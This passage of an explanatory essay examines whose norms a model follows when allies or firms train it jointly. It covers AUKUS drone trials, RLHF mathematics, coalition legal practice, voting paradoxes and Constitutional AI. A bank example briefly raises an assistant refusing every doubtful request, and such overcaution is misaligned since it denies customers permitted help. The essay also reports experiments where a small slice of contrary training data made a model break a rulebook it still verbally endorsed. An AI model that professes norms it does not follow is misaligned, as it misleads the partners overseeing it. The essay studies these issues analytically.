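# Whose values does a model encode when partners with conflicting norms train it together?

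## Joint training and the ways partners' norms conflict

In joint training, two or more organisations or states shape the same AI model. They may contribute data, feedback, rules, computing power or weights (the numbers inside a model that determine its output). Each partner also has norms, which are rules that require, permit or forbid conduct and may come from law, military rules of engagement or an ethical code. Where norms conflict, one model cannot always satisfy every partner, and even its makers may not know whose norms it follows. Most of the relevant research belongs to pluralistic alignment, a field that tries to make models reflect or serve several sets of values instead of one average. Its experiments mostly use survey populations or groups of annotators in place of organisations, so evidence about partners with binding rules of their own has to come from practice. One public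 case is military.

### The AUKUS trials

In April 2023 Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States tested jointly developed AI models on drones in the south of England. Pillar II of AUKUS, their security partnership, covers AI and other advanced technology. The UK Ministry of Defence reported in *World first as UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial* (2023) that mixed teams built models to detect and track military vehicles, flew them on different countries' drones, retrained them in flight and exchanged them. Hugh Jeffrey, an Australian defence official, described models that were updated with new targets close to the action and sent straight to all three partners.

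The official accounts contain almost nothing about whose rules governed these models. The British release and the US Department of Defense's *AUKUS Partners Demonstrate Advanced Capabilities Trial* both refer to "shared values of safe and responsible AI" without elaborating. The Australian Department of Defence (2023) spoke of "robust and trustworthy AI" and mentioned no rules. None of these accounts names a legal standard or explains who could veto a new type of target. These omissions are weak evidence, because governments rarely publish rules of engagement. The trial was also a surveillance mission, so the hardest rules, those on the use of force, may not have come up.

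They came closer in 2024, when the partners met again at Project Convergence, an exercise that the US Army hosts. A British drone detected opposing forces, another drone supplied detailed images, and a uniformed "AI officer" checked the result before an Australian drone performed a simulated strike, as Inside Unmanned Systems reported in *AUKUS Tests Autonomous, AI-enabled Sensing Systems*. Kimberly Sablon, a US defence official, told the magazine that the three countries could now use any combination of their datasets, models, algorithms and platforms. The UK government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials* promises "context-appropriate meaningful human control", a phrase that doesn't specify which country decides what suits the context. The most direct official statement on rules is in the British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026), which says that getting rules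 agreed between the three countries was "a key part" of a drone-swarm experiment that year. The Army did not publish the rules or say whether any country had given way.

Shared values are not enough to prevent conflict, because each of the three countries keeps its own legal authority. Samuel White, a military lawyer writing for the Australian university UNSW (2026), points out that an ally's approval of an operation does not authorize Australian forces to join it. Australian personnel remain subject to Australian military law whatever their commander's nationality. White also notes that a targeting recommendation may pass through several national systems before it reaches the person who approves an attack. White is discussing command, not training, but if one of those systems is a jointly trained model, its recommendation already reflects whatever rule it learned in training.

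The AUKUS models recognise vehicles in images, so norms can influence them in only a few ways, such as through image labels or the confidence threshold for a detection. Norms can influence language models in many more ways, and nearly all the experimental evidence is about language models.

### Where a partner can influence a model

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, which produces the base model. Whoever selects the documents decides which languages, laws and histories the model knows best. Partners rarely make this decision together, and most join after pretraining, because only a few countries can build a frontier model, as OpenAI noted in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026).

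Partners might train a model together using a constitution, a written statement of principles for the model's behaviour. Developers can generate articles, memos and stories about the constitution and continue pretraining on them before the model learns to chat. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) calls this step alignment midtraining. Developers can also have another model judge responses against the constitution, which is cheap but may pass on the judge's biases.

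Supervised examples come next. These are prompts paired with the answers the developer wants. A partner who writes them demonstrates its norms without having to state them.

After that, developers usually turn to reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. These judgements are the preference data. A second model, the reward model, learns from them to give every response a score. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) sets out the usual formula, which goes back to work by Bradley and Terry in 1952. For a prompt $x$, the probability that people prefer response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ is

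$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $R$ is the score and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Note what is missing: the formula has no term for who made the comparison. If two partners put their judgements into one dataset, the reward model still learns a single score for each response.

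The language model then trains to produce high-scoring responses, minus a cost for drifting away from its earlier behaviour:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big].$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before RLHF, and KL measures how far $\pi_\theta$ has moved from that copy. $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. At the optimum, if one response scores one point higher than another, training multiplies the odds of the first over the second by $e^{1/\beta}$. That factor is 2.7 when $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$. Raising $\beta$ therefore shifts influence from whoever supplied the preference data to whoever shaped the model before RLHF.

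Anyone who holds the weights can continue tuning the model after this. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that RLHF is now one component of a longer process that also includes supervised tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats RLHF as an ongoing process because developers keep revising the preference data, the safety policies and the reward model in production. An agreement that partners reach on the first version of a model may therefore not hold for the next one.

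### Four arrangements

The simplest way to train a model jointly is to pool data, with all partners contributing examples or judgements to a single training set. AUKUS has done this with battlefield images. Sablon, in an account from the Australian Department of Defence (2024), saw a strength in the coalition no longer training its systems solely on US operational data. Pooling makes it hard to tell afterwards which partner's data shaped which parts of the model's behaviour, and the partner with the most examples has the most influence unless the training corrects for the size of each partner's dataset.

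In federated training, partners keep their data on their own systems and send only weights, updates or scores to a coordinator, who combines them. Project Tapestry works in roughly this way. When Sablon spoke of wanting to "federate AI capabilities across the coalition", she seems to have meant sharing models and tools, not federated training.

Partners can also tune one model in turn. The exchange of models in April 2023 came close to this, and such exchanges have continued. In the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026), Australian defence scientist Hing-Wah Kwok praised the ability to retrain models in the field and rapidly exchange them with partners. The order of tuning matters because each partner starts from the model the previous one tuned and can overwrite that partner's changes.

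Finally, partners can share a base model and each make a derivative model, a copy that it tunes further and controls alone. OpenAI's localised versions of ChatGPT resemble this, except that OpenAI keeps much of the control. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, reported that the company was working with G42, an AI conglomerate in Abu Dhabi, on a version for the government of the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI would adapt the existing model rather than train a new one. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot's political line would be consistent with the monarchy's.

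OpenAI published its own limits on the same day as that report. Some red lines, including a ban on helping with persecution or mass surveillance, apply to every deployment. For products it offers directly to consumers, OpenAI also committed that localisation may change tone but never the substance or balance of facts. It is unclear whether this commitment covers a version for government use. With separate derivatives, partners' conflicting norms don't have to be reconciled in a single model, but somebody still has to decide which norms all the derivatives share.

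### Four kinds of conflict

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that calling a system aligned makes little sense without saying for whom. A system can perform almost perfectly, with everyone able to see what it does, and still serve one group at the expense of another. However, "conflicting values" covers disagreements that need quite different remedies. These disagreements are easier to distinguish by comparing each partner's permitted set, meaning the responses or actions its norms allow in a given situation.

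**One partner forbids what another permits.** Albergotti gives the hypothetical case of a user who asks about gay rights in a country that prohibits the promotion of LGBTQ+ content. The same answer is lawful elsewhere. Refusing breaks neither country's law, because the more liberal country allows the model to answer but does not require it to. This makes the strictest-rule approach, which applies the most restrictive norm, look attractive. However, users in the more liberal country then lose an answer that their own law allows.

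**One partner requires what another forbids.** OpenAI promises that when ChatGPT omits content for legal reasons, the response will tell the user so. If a state banned both the content and any notice of its removal, no response to a user there could satisfy both norms. Choosing the stricter norm would not resolve the conflict, because following either one would break the other. The partners would have to change a norm, split the model into separate versions, or keep it out of that country.

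**Both accept a standard but set different thresholds.** Two armed forces might agree that a model should flag a vehicle as hostile only when it is confident, but one might require 90% confidence and the other 97%. They would then disagree about a detection at 93%. Using the higher threshold satisfies both, unless one of them has a duty to act on detections below it. If the first force must warn nearby troops of any vehicle above 90%, it requires a flag that the second prohibits. "Meaningful human control" raises the same problem, because one country may want an officer to approve each strike while another may accept approval of a whole mission.

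Partners can accept the same rule but disagree about the facts. For example, two partners may both forbid attacks on civilian vehicles and still differ over whether the pickup truck in an image belongs to a militia. Negotiating over rules will not resolve such a disagreement, though better evidence might.

The usual training data obscure these distinctions. A pairwise comparison records which response won, but not whether the annotator followed a prohibition, set a threshold differently or believed something different about the truck. It may also omit how strongly the annotator felt. Partners who want to treat a factual dispute differently from a legal one therefore have to collect annotators' reasons as well as their choices.

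### What it means for a model to encode a norm

Encoding a norm might mean that a model states and endorses it when asked, that it complies in situations like those in its training, or that it complies in situations that its training didn't include. A partner with legal obligations needs all three, especially the last, because no training set covers every case in which the law applies.

Models' stated values are a poor predictor of what they do. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models from American and Chinese developers a standard values questionnaire, then had them choose between courses of action in 3,000 everyday dilemmas from Reddit. The two sets of results had a correlation of only 0.32. The correlation for people was 0.41, not much higher, so the instruments may account for part of the gap. More important for joint training, the ten models made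 nearly identical choices in the dilemmas whichever country they came from, so any differences between the developers' norms did not show in ordinary advice. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) had already found substantial gaps between stated values and chosen actions in six models, which varied with culture and topic. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) found that explicit reasoning does not close the gap either, and that checking and rewriting the final answer worked better than intervening in the reasoning.

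Those studies examined finished models, whereas Baines and colleagues controlled the training, and their results are more worrying for partners. They invented a world in which a model assigns crews to trading runs. A rulebook, the Charter, gives priority to qualified crews who have had the least work, regardless of cost. The competing motive is to pick the cheapest crew. The researchers trained an open model, GLM-4.5-Air, on 190 million tokens (pieces of words) of documents about the Charter, and then on 8,192 worked examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the two motives later led to different choices, the model followed the Charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases in which the cheapest crew was chosen over the one the Charter favored, that figure fell to 13%. In conversation, the two versions of the model discussed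 and endorsed the Charter at about the same rate.

Imagine that one partner had written the Charter and another had supplied the 164 examples. The first could question the model at length and conclude that its norms were safe. (To be fair to the first partner, the other 98% of the examples fitted both motives, so the 164 were the only ones at that stage that told them apart. In a further run, 10% of the examples favoured each side, and both motives still weakened.)

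Models followed norms even less reliably when no worked example covered them. In another experiment, the worked examples consistently favoured the Charter but covered only five of its seven clauses. The model learned those five fully. It followed the other two, which it knew only from the documents, 53% of the time, against 19% for a model that had never seen the Charter. With a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, the difference was smaller, at 37% against 26%. In a separate test with a fictional programming language, compliance with the undemonstrated rules fell as tuning went on.

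The researchers ran most conditions only once, and they expect frontier developers to have better methods than the public ones. No government or company took part, and the fictional Charter carries no penalties. The gap between reciting a rule and following it probably does carry over to real partnerships, since it appeared in commercial models as well as in this invented world. A partner with binding rules would benefit from testing a shared model on cases where its norms and the other partners' require different actions, including cases that no partner put in the training data.

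## Combining conflicting laws and codes into one set of rules

Before training a model, partners can try to merge their norms into one set of rules. Allied armed forces have worked on this problem for decades. They call it legal interoperability, which means managing legal differences so that joint operations stay effective and each ally still obeys its own law. Their practice is the closest evidence available on partners with binding, incompatible rules, although it concerns human commanders rather than models.

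### How military coalitions manage different laws

An ally can't simply adopt the coalition commander's rules. In *Understanding the Challenge of Legal Interoperability in Coalition Operations*, Goddard (2017) explains that a state remains responsible for nearly everything its armed forces do, even when a foreign officer gives the daily orders. For example, Dutch soldiers in Iraq served under a British headquarters, but the European Court of Human Rights attributed their conduct to the Netherlands, which had kept full command and its own rules on the use of force. When two states take part in the same act, each is judged by its own legal obligations, so the same attack can be lawful for one ally and unlawful for the other.

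Goddard traces these differences to four sources. The most visible is treaties: when he wrote, 21 of the 27 other NATO members had joined four major treaties on warfare that the United States had not. Interpretation probably causes more trouble. The United States counts objects that sustain an enemy's war effort, including some economic targets, as military objectives, while many of its allies consider them civilian. Allies can also agree on a rule but apply it differently to the same building. Finally, they differ in how much legal risk they accept. A state under the European Convention on Human Rights can lose a case in a court whose judgments bind it, whereas the UN's Human Rights Committee can only declare that a state has acted unlawfully. This last difference is easy to overlook in joint training, because two partners may share a norm and agree about the facts, yet one will still want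 the model to leave a wider margin before breaking the norm.

Coalitions can set their rules in two broad ways. They can apply the strictest member's position on each point to everyone, or they can prohibit only what every member prohibits and leave each state to restrict its own forces further. Zwanenburg (2014), in *International humanitarian law interoperability in multinational operations*, notes that in practice coalitions usually combine the two.

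NATO accommodates its members' conflicting rules through caveats. Members agree on a common plan by consensus, and each may then declare limits on how commanders can use its forces, including departures from the agreed rules of engagement. Coalition staff often draw up a matrix of national positions so commanders know what each force may do. For individual missions, a state can appoint a "red-card holder", who examines a proposed target in parallel with the coalition commander and can veto the use of that state's people or equipment. Soldiers in the field therefore follow both national and coalition rules.

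Some of these devices have a counterpart in a trained model and others depend on each partner keeping its own decision-maker.

| Coalition device | How it works | Counterpart in a jointly trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Common rules of engagement | All forces follow one set of rules | A shared constitution or shared training examples |
| National caveat | A state limits what its own forces may do | A rule that applies only when the model serves that partner |
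| Matrix of positions | Staff record each state's view on likely issues | A test set that every partner labels separately |
| Division of tasks | Commanders give a mission to a force whose law allows it | Derivative models, or software that sends each request to a suitable model |
| Red card | A national representative vetoes a mission | None in the weights; a person or separate system must be able to block the output |
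| Withdrawal | A state pulls out its forces | Partial: a partner can stop contributing, but its data have already shaped the weights |

The red card is the hardest to replace because its holder sees the intelligence on a particular target before the strike, whereas training takes place before that target is known. A partner can veto a training example or the release of a model, but neither veto lets it block a particular action. To keep that power, partners need a person to check the model's output before it takes effect, as the AUKUS partners did when an officer checked detections before a simulated strike.

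States classify their caveats, as Zwanenburg points out, but a partner that trains a caveat into shared weights can no longer keep it fully secret. Any other partner with access can infer the limit by putting enough hypothetical cases to the model. Leaving caveats out also has a drawback. Stanley-Lockman (2021) warns in *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox* that if countries build decision-support systems on different legal and policy assumptions, coalitions may field systems that some partners cannot use.

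### Cooperating with allies outside a treaty

The Convention on Cluster Munitions is a rare case in which states wrote down how far they may cooperate with allies whose rules contradict their own. In the UK Government's text of the treaty, Article 1 forbids members to use, develop, stockpile or transfer these weapons, which scatter explosive bomblets over a wide area, or to assist anyone else in doing so. The ban on assistance goes beyond the general law. Goddard notes that under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, helping another state is wrongful only if the act would be unlawful for both states. Without a special clause, a state that had given up a weapon could lawfully help an ally use it.

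During the negotiations, several governments worried that routine work with non-members would break the ban on assistance. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains that Article 21 was the response. Its third paragraph, in the UK Government's text, allows members to "engage in military cooperation and operations" with non-members that might do what the treaty forbids to members. The fourth paragraph still bars a member from developing, acquiring, stockpiling, transferring or using cluster munitions itself, and from expressly requesting their use when it has exclusive control over the choice of munition.

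Members and campaigners have disagreed about this compromise. Human Rights Watch (2010) maintained that the ban on assistance continues to apply during joint operations. Other campaigners objected that the article left the matter ambiguous (Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, 2011). In 2015 the treaty's members condemned any use of cluster munitions by anyone, but Australia, Canada, Lithuania and the United Kingdom entered reservations because they considered so absolute a condemnation incompatible with Article 21 (Human Rights Watch, 2021). The British position has a practical basis. In a House of Lords debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Cluster Munitions Convention*, the government said its forces had operated effectively with all their allies, including in combat, whether or not those allies had joined the treaty.

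Article 21 works because allied forces can divide their tasks. A British crew can fly beside an American one and leave the choice of munition to the Americans. Training a model together blurs this division. Suppose a member state contributes images to a targeting model, and a non-member later uses the model to aim cluster munitions. The member hasn't used the weapon, and the third paragraph may well cover its contribution as military cooperation. But if the model also recommends munitions, it is hard to say whose recommendation that is, or whether the member has helped to develop part of a weapon. The treaty's wording doesn't settle either point. A cautious member would divide the tasks in software too, by keeping the choice of munitions out of the shared model.

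### The strictest rule as an intersection

For partners who want one model with one behaviour, the natural candidate is the strictest-rule approach. It has a simple formal version. Let $S_i(x)$ be the permitted set of partner $i$ in situation $x$. With $n$ partners, the model may choose only from

$$S(x) = S_1(x) \cap S_2(x) \cap \dots \cap S_n(x),$$

the responses that all of them permit. Prohibiting only what every partner prohibits corresponds to the union of the permitted sets, meaning everything that at least one partner permits. A union is safe only if somebody afterwards applies each partner's own restrictions to the output.

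Suppose banks in three countries train an assistant together, and a customer asks it to split a large transfer into several small ones. The assistant can do one of four things: comply without a warning, comply with a warning that the pattern may look like evasion of the law, refuse without reporting the request, or report the request to an authority. The countries' laws allow the following.

| Response | Bank A | Bank B | Bank C | All three |
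|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | Yes | No | No | No |
| Comply with a warning | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| Refuse | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| Report to an authority | No | Yes | No | No |

Two responses remain in the intersection, so the partners need a second rule for choosing between them. Without one, the assistant could refuse every doubtful request, which would satisfy all three banks but be of little use to their customers. The partners might tell the model to pick the most helpful remaining response, which here means complying and adding a warning.

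Now suppose that Bank B's country makes such reports compulsory. Bank B's permitted set shrinks to a single response, reporting. Bank A's country still forbids the disclosure, so Bank A's set contains only the other three responses, and the intersection of the two sets is empty.

The two cases differ because a prohibition rules out particular responses, while a duty rules out every response that fails to fulfil it. As long as all partners' norms allow refusal, the intersection of their permitted responses includes at least refusal. The strictest-rule approach therefore suits partners whose norms only forbid things. Partners with duties to report, warn or protect have to find the conflicts beforehand and may need to handle them outside the shared model. For example, a human compliance officer at Bank B could file the report, provided that the assistant there handles only Bank B's own customers.

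Comparing partners two at a time won't find every conflict. Suppose Bank A must serve the customer, with or without a warning. Bank B may either serve with a warning or refuse. Bank C may serve or refuse but must not warn, since a warning would tip off a suspect. A and B can agree to serve with a warning, B and C to refuse, and A and C to serve without a warning, but no response is acceptable to all three. A coalition built from bilateral agreements could easily miss this conflict.

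Even where the intersection isn't empty, it shrinks as partners join. If each of $n$ partners permits a share $p$ of the options, and their choices are independent, the share they all permit averages $p^n$. With $p = 0.9$, two partners leave 81% of the options, three leave 73%, and seven leave about 48%. An alliance with 32 members, like NATO, would leave about 3%.

Independence is a strong assumption, and without it the share of options that survives could be higher or lower. If all seven partners prohibit the same tenth of the options, 90% survive. If each prohibits a different tenth, only 30% do. For armed forces, the share is probably toward the higher end, since every state has joined the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and, as Goddard notes, much of the remaining law of war binds all states by custom. But averaging over all options can understate the effect on a partner, because most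 of what people ask of a model is lawful everywhere. The losses fall on the contested requests, which may be the ones the partner wanted the model for.

Goddard has two further criticisms of the strictest rule. First, it can restrain conduct for which the strict state is not responsible, as when the laws of B and C deny Bank A's customers plain compliance. Second, states that agree to identical rules may still interpret them differently, so agreement on a text can hide the disagreement it was meant to end. A model trained on the text will adopt one interpretation, and the partners may not notice which until they disagree over a case.

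### When partners vote on what is lawful

If the intersection is empty or too small to be useful, partners might vote instead. Voting on legal judgements has a weakness called the doctrinal paradox, which legal scholars first described in courts with several judges.

Suppose three partners agree on a simplified law. An attack is lawful if and only if the target is a military objective (condition P) and the expected harm to civilians is not excessive (condition Q). They disagree about one attack:

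| | P: military objective | Q: harm not excessive | Lawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Partner 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Partner 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | **No** |

Every partner has reasoned correctly, but the majorities accept both conditions and reject the conclusion that follows from them, because different partners make up the majority for each condition. With more conditions, the vote against the conclusion can even be unanimous. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives the example of three workers deciding whether to forgo a pay rise to buy a safety device. They should do so if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different condition, so every condition passes by two votes to one, but nobody favours the purchase.

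If partners in joint training settled every label by majority vote, they would label this attack as aimed at a military objective, not excessively harmful, and unlawful. Together, these labels contradict a rule that all three partners accept. A model trained on many such cases might learn an exception that no partner intended, or become unreliable in borderline cases.

List and Pettit proved that a whole class of aggregation rules must fail in the same way as simple majority voting. Their theorem concerns a group of two or more members who judge at least the propositions P, Q, "P and Q", and the negation of "P and Q". Each member's judgements are complete (the member accepts each proposition or its negation), consistent (never both) and deductively closed (the member also accepts whatever follows from the propositions they accept). The theorem puts three conditions on the aggregation rule.

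- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of such judgements.
- **Anonymity:** only the judgements count, so the result stays the same if members exchange them.
- **Systematicity:** the group's judgement on a proposition depends only on the members' judgements on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

No aggregation rule satisfies all three and always produces group judgements that are themselves complete, consistent and deductively closed.

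The attack shows why, because under anonymity and systematicity only the number of partners who accept a proposition matters. P has two supporters, Q has two, and so does the claim that P and Q are not both true. The group must therefore accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, completeness requires it to accept that P and Q are both true, which implies P, a proposition it has rejected. The same problem arises in larger odd-sized groups, because adding pairs of partners, one who accepts both P and Q and one who accepts neither, keeps the three counts equal. For even-sized groups, the proof uses a tie between "P and Q" and its negation.

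This is a result in logic, so it applies to states as much as to judges or annotators. The only way to avoid it is to drop one of its assumptions.

### Ways around the theorem

The partners can vote on the conditions, P and Q, and derive the conclusion from the results, which makes the attack lawful. This gives up systematicity, since the group's conclusion no longer depends on what members think of that conclusion. The advantage for training is that the model receives consistent labels, along with reasons it can apply to new cases. But two of the three partners believe the attack is unlawful, and the workers' example shows that with three conditions, all of them might. The partners must also agree on which propositions count as conditions, and List and Pettit warn that people often start from different ones. Partners can also vote strategically. For example, Partner 3 could reverse the outcome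 by pretending to doubt Q.

If the partners vote directly on whether the attack is lawful, they reject it by two to one. This verdict reflects what most partners think about the attack, but they don't share a reason for it, because Partners 2 and 3 object to different things. A model that learns from verdicts alone has to guess the rule behind them. A majority can also err by permitting an unlawful attack. If Partner 2 had accepted both conditions, the vote would have approved an attack that Partner 3 considers illegal.

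This objection is close to decisive for partners with binding law under both kinds of vote, because a state cannot defend itself in its own courts by saying that its allies outvoted it. Voting is easier to defend on questions of fact, such as whether a vehicle belongs to a militia, than on whether a partner has met its own legal obligations.

The partners could each be given authority over one question, much as a coalition divides tasks. Partner 2 might decide P because it has the best intelligence on targets, and Partner 3 might decide Q because it has better estimates of blast damage. Partner 2 accepts P and Partner 3 accepts Q, so the attack is ruled lawful, although both think it is unlawful. If they were the only two partners, they would have approved an attack that both reject.

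Dietrich and List (2004) proved in *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation* that this conflict is also general. Suppose that at least two members each decide at least one question, that the group must adopt any judgement on which everyone agrees, and that the rule must handle every combination of individual judgements. If all the questions are linked, roughly in the sense that views on any two can clash once the group takes a position on others, no aggregation rule can meet these conditions and always produce consistent judgements. The conflict disappears if each member's questions have no bearing on the others', or if members defer to each other's decisions. If Partner 2 had accepted Partner 3's finding on Q, it would have judged the attack lawful. But Goddard observes that states hesitate to rely on an ally's decision about lethal force even when both apply identical standards.

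*The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) reviews the main less obvious ways to avoid inconsistency, which have their own drawbacks. If the partners drop anonymity but keep every other condition, the only option left is dictatorship, in which one fixed member's judgements always become the group's. Raising the voting threshold works better. Let $k$ be the size of the largest set of propositions on the agenda that contradict one another only when taken all together. Here $k = 3$, because that set is P, Q and "not lawful". Any threshold above $(k-1)/k$ guarantees consistency, because the majorities must share at least one member and that member's own judgements are consistent. Seven partners would need five votes, and three would need unanimity. But the group will often reach no verdict, and a model always produces some response, so the partners must specify what it does when they have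 not agreed. If it refuses in those cases, and approving an action takes unanimity, the partners are again applying the strictest rule.

Partners could also choose the consistent set of judgements that differs from their own in the fewest places. For the attack, this produces a three-way tie. Adopting any one partner's judgements as the group's produces four disagreements in total, and rejecting both conditions produces five. The method therefore rules out only the option that no partner proposed and does not choose among the three partners' positions.

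Majority voting works when the partners can be ordered along a single dimension, such as from strict to permissive, so that the supporters of any proposition all fall on one side of its opponents. With an odd number of partners, the group's judgements then match the middle partner's. The paradox arises when partners are strict about different things, as Partners 2 and 3 are. Coalition staff could check for this in a table of the partners' positions before anyone labels data.

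A more ambitious proposal, Jiminy, is a moral adviser for an artificial agent whose stakeholders have different rules. It dates back to *The Jiminy Advisor* (2018). *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes it as a program that represents the stakeholders' norms as explicit logical rules. The program first compares the arguments that these rules generate, since one argument may defeat another and end the dispute. If that fails, it checks whether the combined rulebooks resolve the dilemma. It uses context-sensitive rules to decide which stakeholder takes precedence only if both steps fail. Because the rules and arguments are explicit, people can trace the reasons for a decision, which is much harder with norms that exist only in a model's weights.

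The 2026 text uses a smart home as its worked example, and a household can accept losing an argument more easily than a state can accept breaking its own statute. Still, the order of the steps seems right for partners like the banks. Comparing arguments might show that Bank A's secrecy law has an exception for suspected crime, and the assistant could then report the transfer without overruling anyone. Otherwise, the last step is to choose between the two laws, which will put one bank in breach.

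## Training a model on a shared written constitution

Jiminy requires norms written as logical rules. Developers of language models more often write norms in ordinary language, as a constitution, and use the text to produce training data. A constitution in ordinary language suits partners who have to show their agreement to lawyers, officers or voters. But a model learns from it only indirectly, through the judgements that people or other models make when they apply it, and those judgements can differ greatly from what the partners meant.

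### How a principle becomes a training example

Anthropic introduced the standard method, Constitutional AI, in 2022. Developers write principles as instructions to a judge, usually a language model. One such principle is "Choose the response that is most respectful." The model in training gives two responses to the same prompt, and the judge uses a principle to pick one. These choices become the preference data for RLHF.

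Human judges can also compare responses against a constitution. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that annotators in ordinary RLHF already do something like this, because developers ask them whether a response is helpful or harmless, not whether they personally like it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) favours a written constitution because the public can read and debate it, whereas crowdworkers' choices are opaque. That advantage applies only to the text, because the reward model learns only from the judge's choices, which can be just as opaque as a crowdworker's.

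Suppose the AUKUS countries put "meaningful human control" into a constitution. One ally wants an officer to approve each strike, while another accepts approval of a whole mission, and both can sign. But when the judge model compares a plan that waits for approval of each strike with one that doesn't, its choice will depend on how its own training happened to treat the phrase, possibly without either ally's involvement. If it favours the first plan, the model being trained learns the first ally's interpretation instead of the second's, although nobody has broken the agreement.

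Contradictory clauses are harder to notice. Anthropic's original method judges each comparison by a single principle drawn at random, so two contradictory principles are never applied together and instead produce opposite labels. If both are drawn equally often, the reward model scores the two responses the same, and training leaves the language model's odds of choosing between them unchanged. If one principle appears in three different wordings and its rival in only one, the first wins 75% of the labels, which gives its preferred response a reward lead of $\ln 3$, or about 1.1 points. Training then multiplies the odds of that response by $3^{1/\beta}$, which is 3 when $\beta = 1$ and about 59,000 when $\beta = 0.1$. These figures assume that the judge always follows the principle it receives. A partner can therefore gain influence by getting its favourite idea into several clauses, and a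 lawyer reading the text might well miss this.

### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, built the first language model trained on principles chosen by the public. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited a sample of 1,002 American adults that matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They admitted only people who had read about or discussed generative AI, because pilots without this filter had attracted spam.

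Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. Participants added more than a thousand and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and statements they considered irrelevant, 275 remained.

To choose among these, the researchers used a measure called group-aware consensus. Polis sorted voters into opinion groups by their voting patterns, and here it found two, one nearly twice the size of the other. A statement's score is the product of the support it has in each group:

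$$\mathrm{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s).$$

A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to enter the public constitution, so one that 85% of each group supported would just have missed. The researchers chose this threshold so that the constitution would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* fairly calls the process a kind of majority rule, but it is a demanding kind. Because the score multiplies the groups' levels of support, a group of any size can keep a statement out.

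If the measure treats each partner with binding rules as a group with a single vote, each partner's support for a clause is either 0 or 1, and a clause gets in only when everyone accepts it. Consensus therefore drops every prohibition that any partner declines to endorse, which is nearly the opposite of the strictest-rule approach. If Bank A's law forbids disclosure and Bank B won't accept that clause, the shared text has no rule on disclosure. Partners who write a constitution by consensus would need a separate way to add the laws that bind only one of them.

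Before the vote, the researchers also removed at least one duty, "The AI should report illegal activity", because their model could not report anything. That was reasonable for a chatbot in 2023, but a model that can send email could report illegal activity. Duties of this kind can leave partners with no response that all of them permit.

The public's constitution shared roughly half its concepts with Anthropic's. Anthropic had drawn on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and many of its principles discouraged bad behaviour. The public's principles mostly described good behaviour and put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Some were very vague. For example, an instruction to choose the response that "has the most good qualities" leaves the judge to supply the whole standard.

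The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine categories of a test of social stereotypes. The two models scored nearly the same in language and mathematics, and human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. On harmlessness, the raters slightly favoured the model trained on Anthropic's constitution, by 22 Elo points, which is equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons. This difference was only just statistically significant.

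The models also handled contested subjects differently. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other declined to answer. On political survey questions, the public's model declined more often, and its answers matched those of every American political group two to three percentage points less closely. The model trained on the public's rules therefore reflected the public's opinions less well, probably because the public had asked for impartiality. A partner can't learn how its staff or citizens want a model to behave by surveying their beliefs.

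Huang and colleagues did not measure whether the model followed any particular principle, and they left trade-offs between principles up to the model. A year later, *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far a model trained this way follows a specific principle. Baines and colleagues have since investigated this in their Charter experiments, which used an invented setting, and the results should worry partners. The participants in Huang and colleagues' public process also had little to disagree about. They lived in one country, none of them was defending a legal obligation, and a clear majority voted the same way on most statements. The process showed that a group can write a constitution and that the text changes a model's behaviour, but it did not test what happens when one member cannot legally accept the result.

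### The BigScience charter

Institutions in many countries agreed on an ethical charter through BigScience, an open research collaboration that built BLOOM, a multilingual language model with 176 billion parameters. The project grew out of a grant of computing time on a French public supercomputer. More than 1,200 people registered, including linguists, philosophers, lawyers and engineers, according to *BLOOM* (2022).

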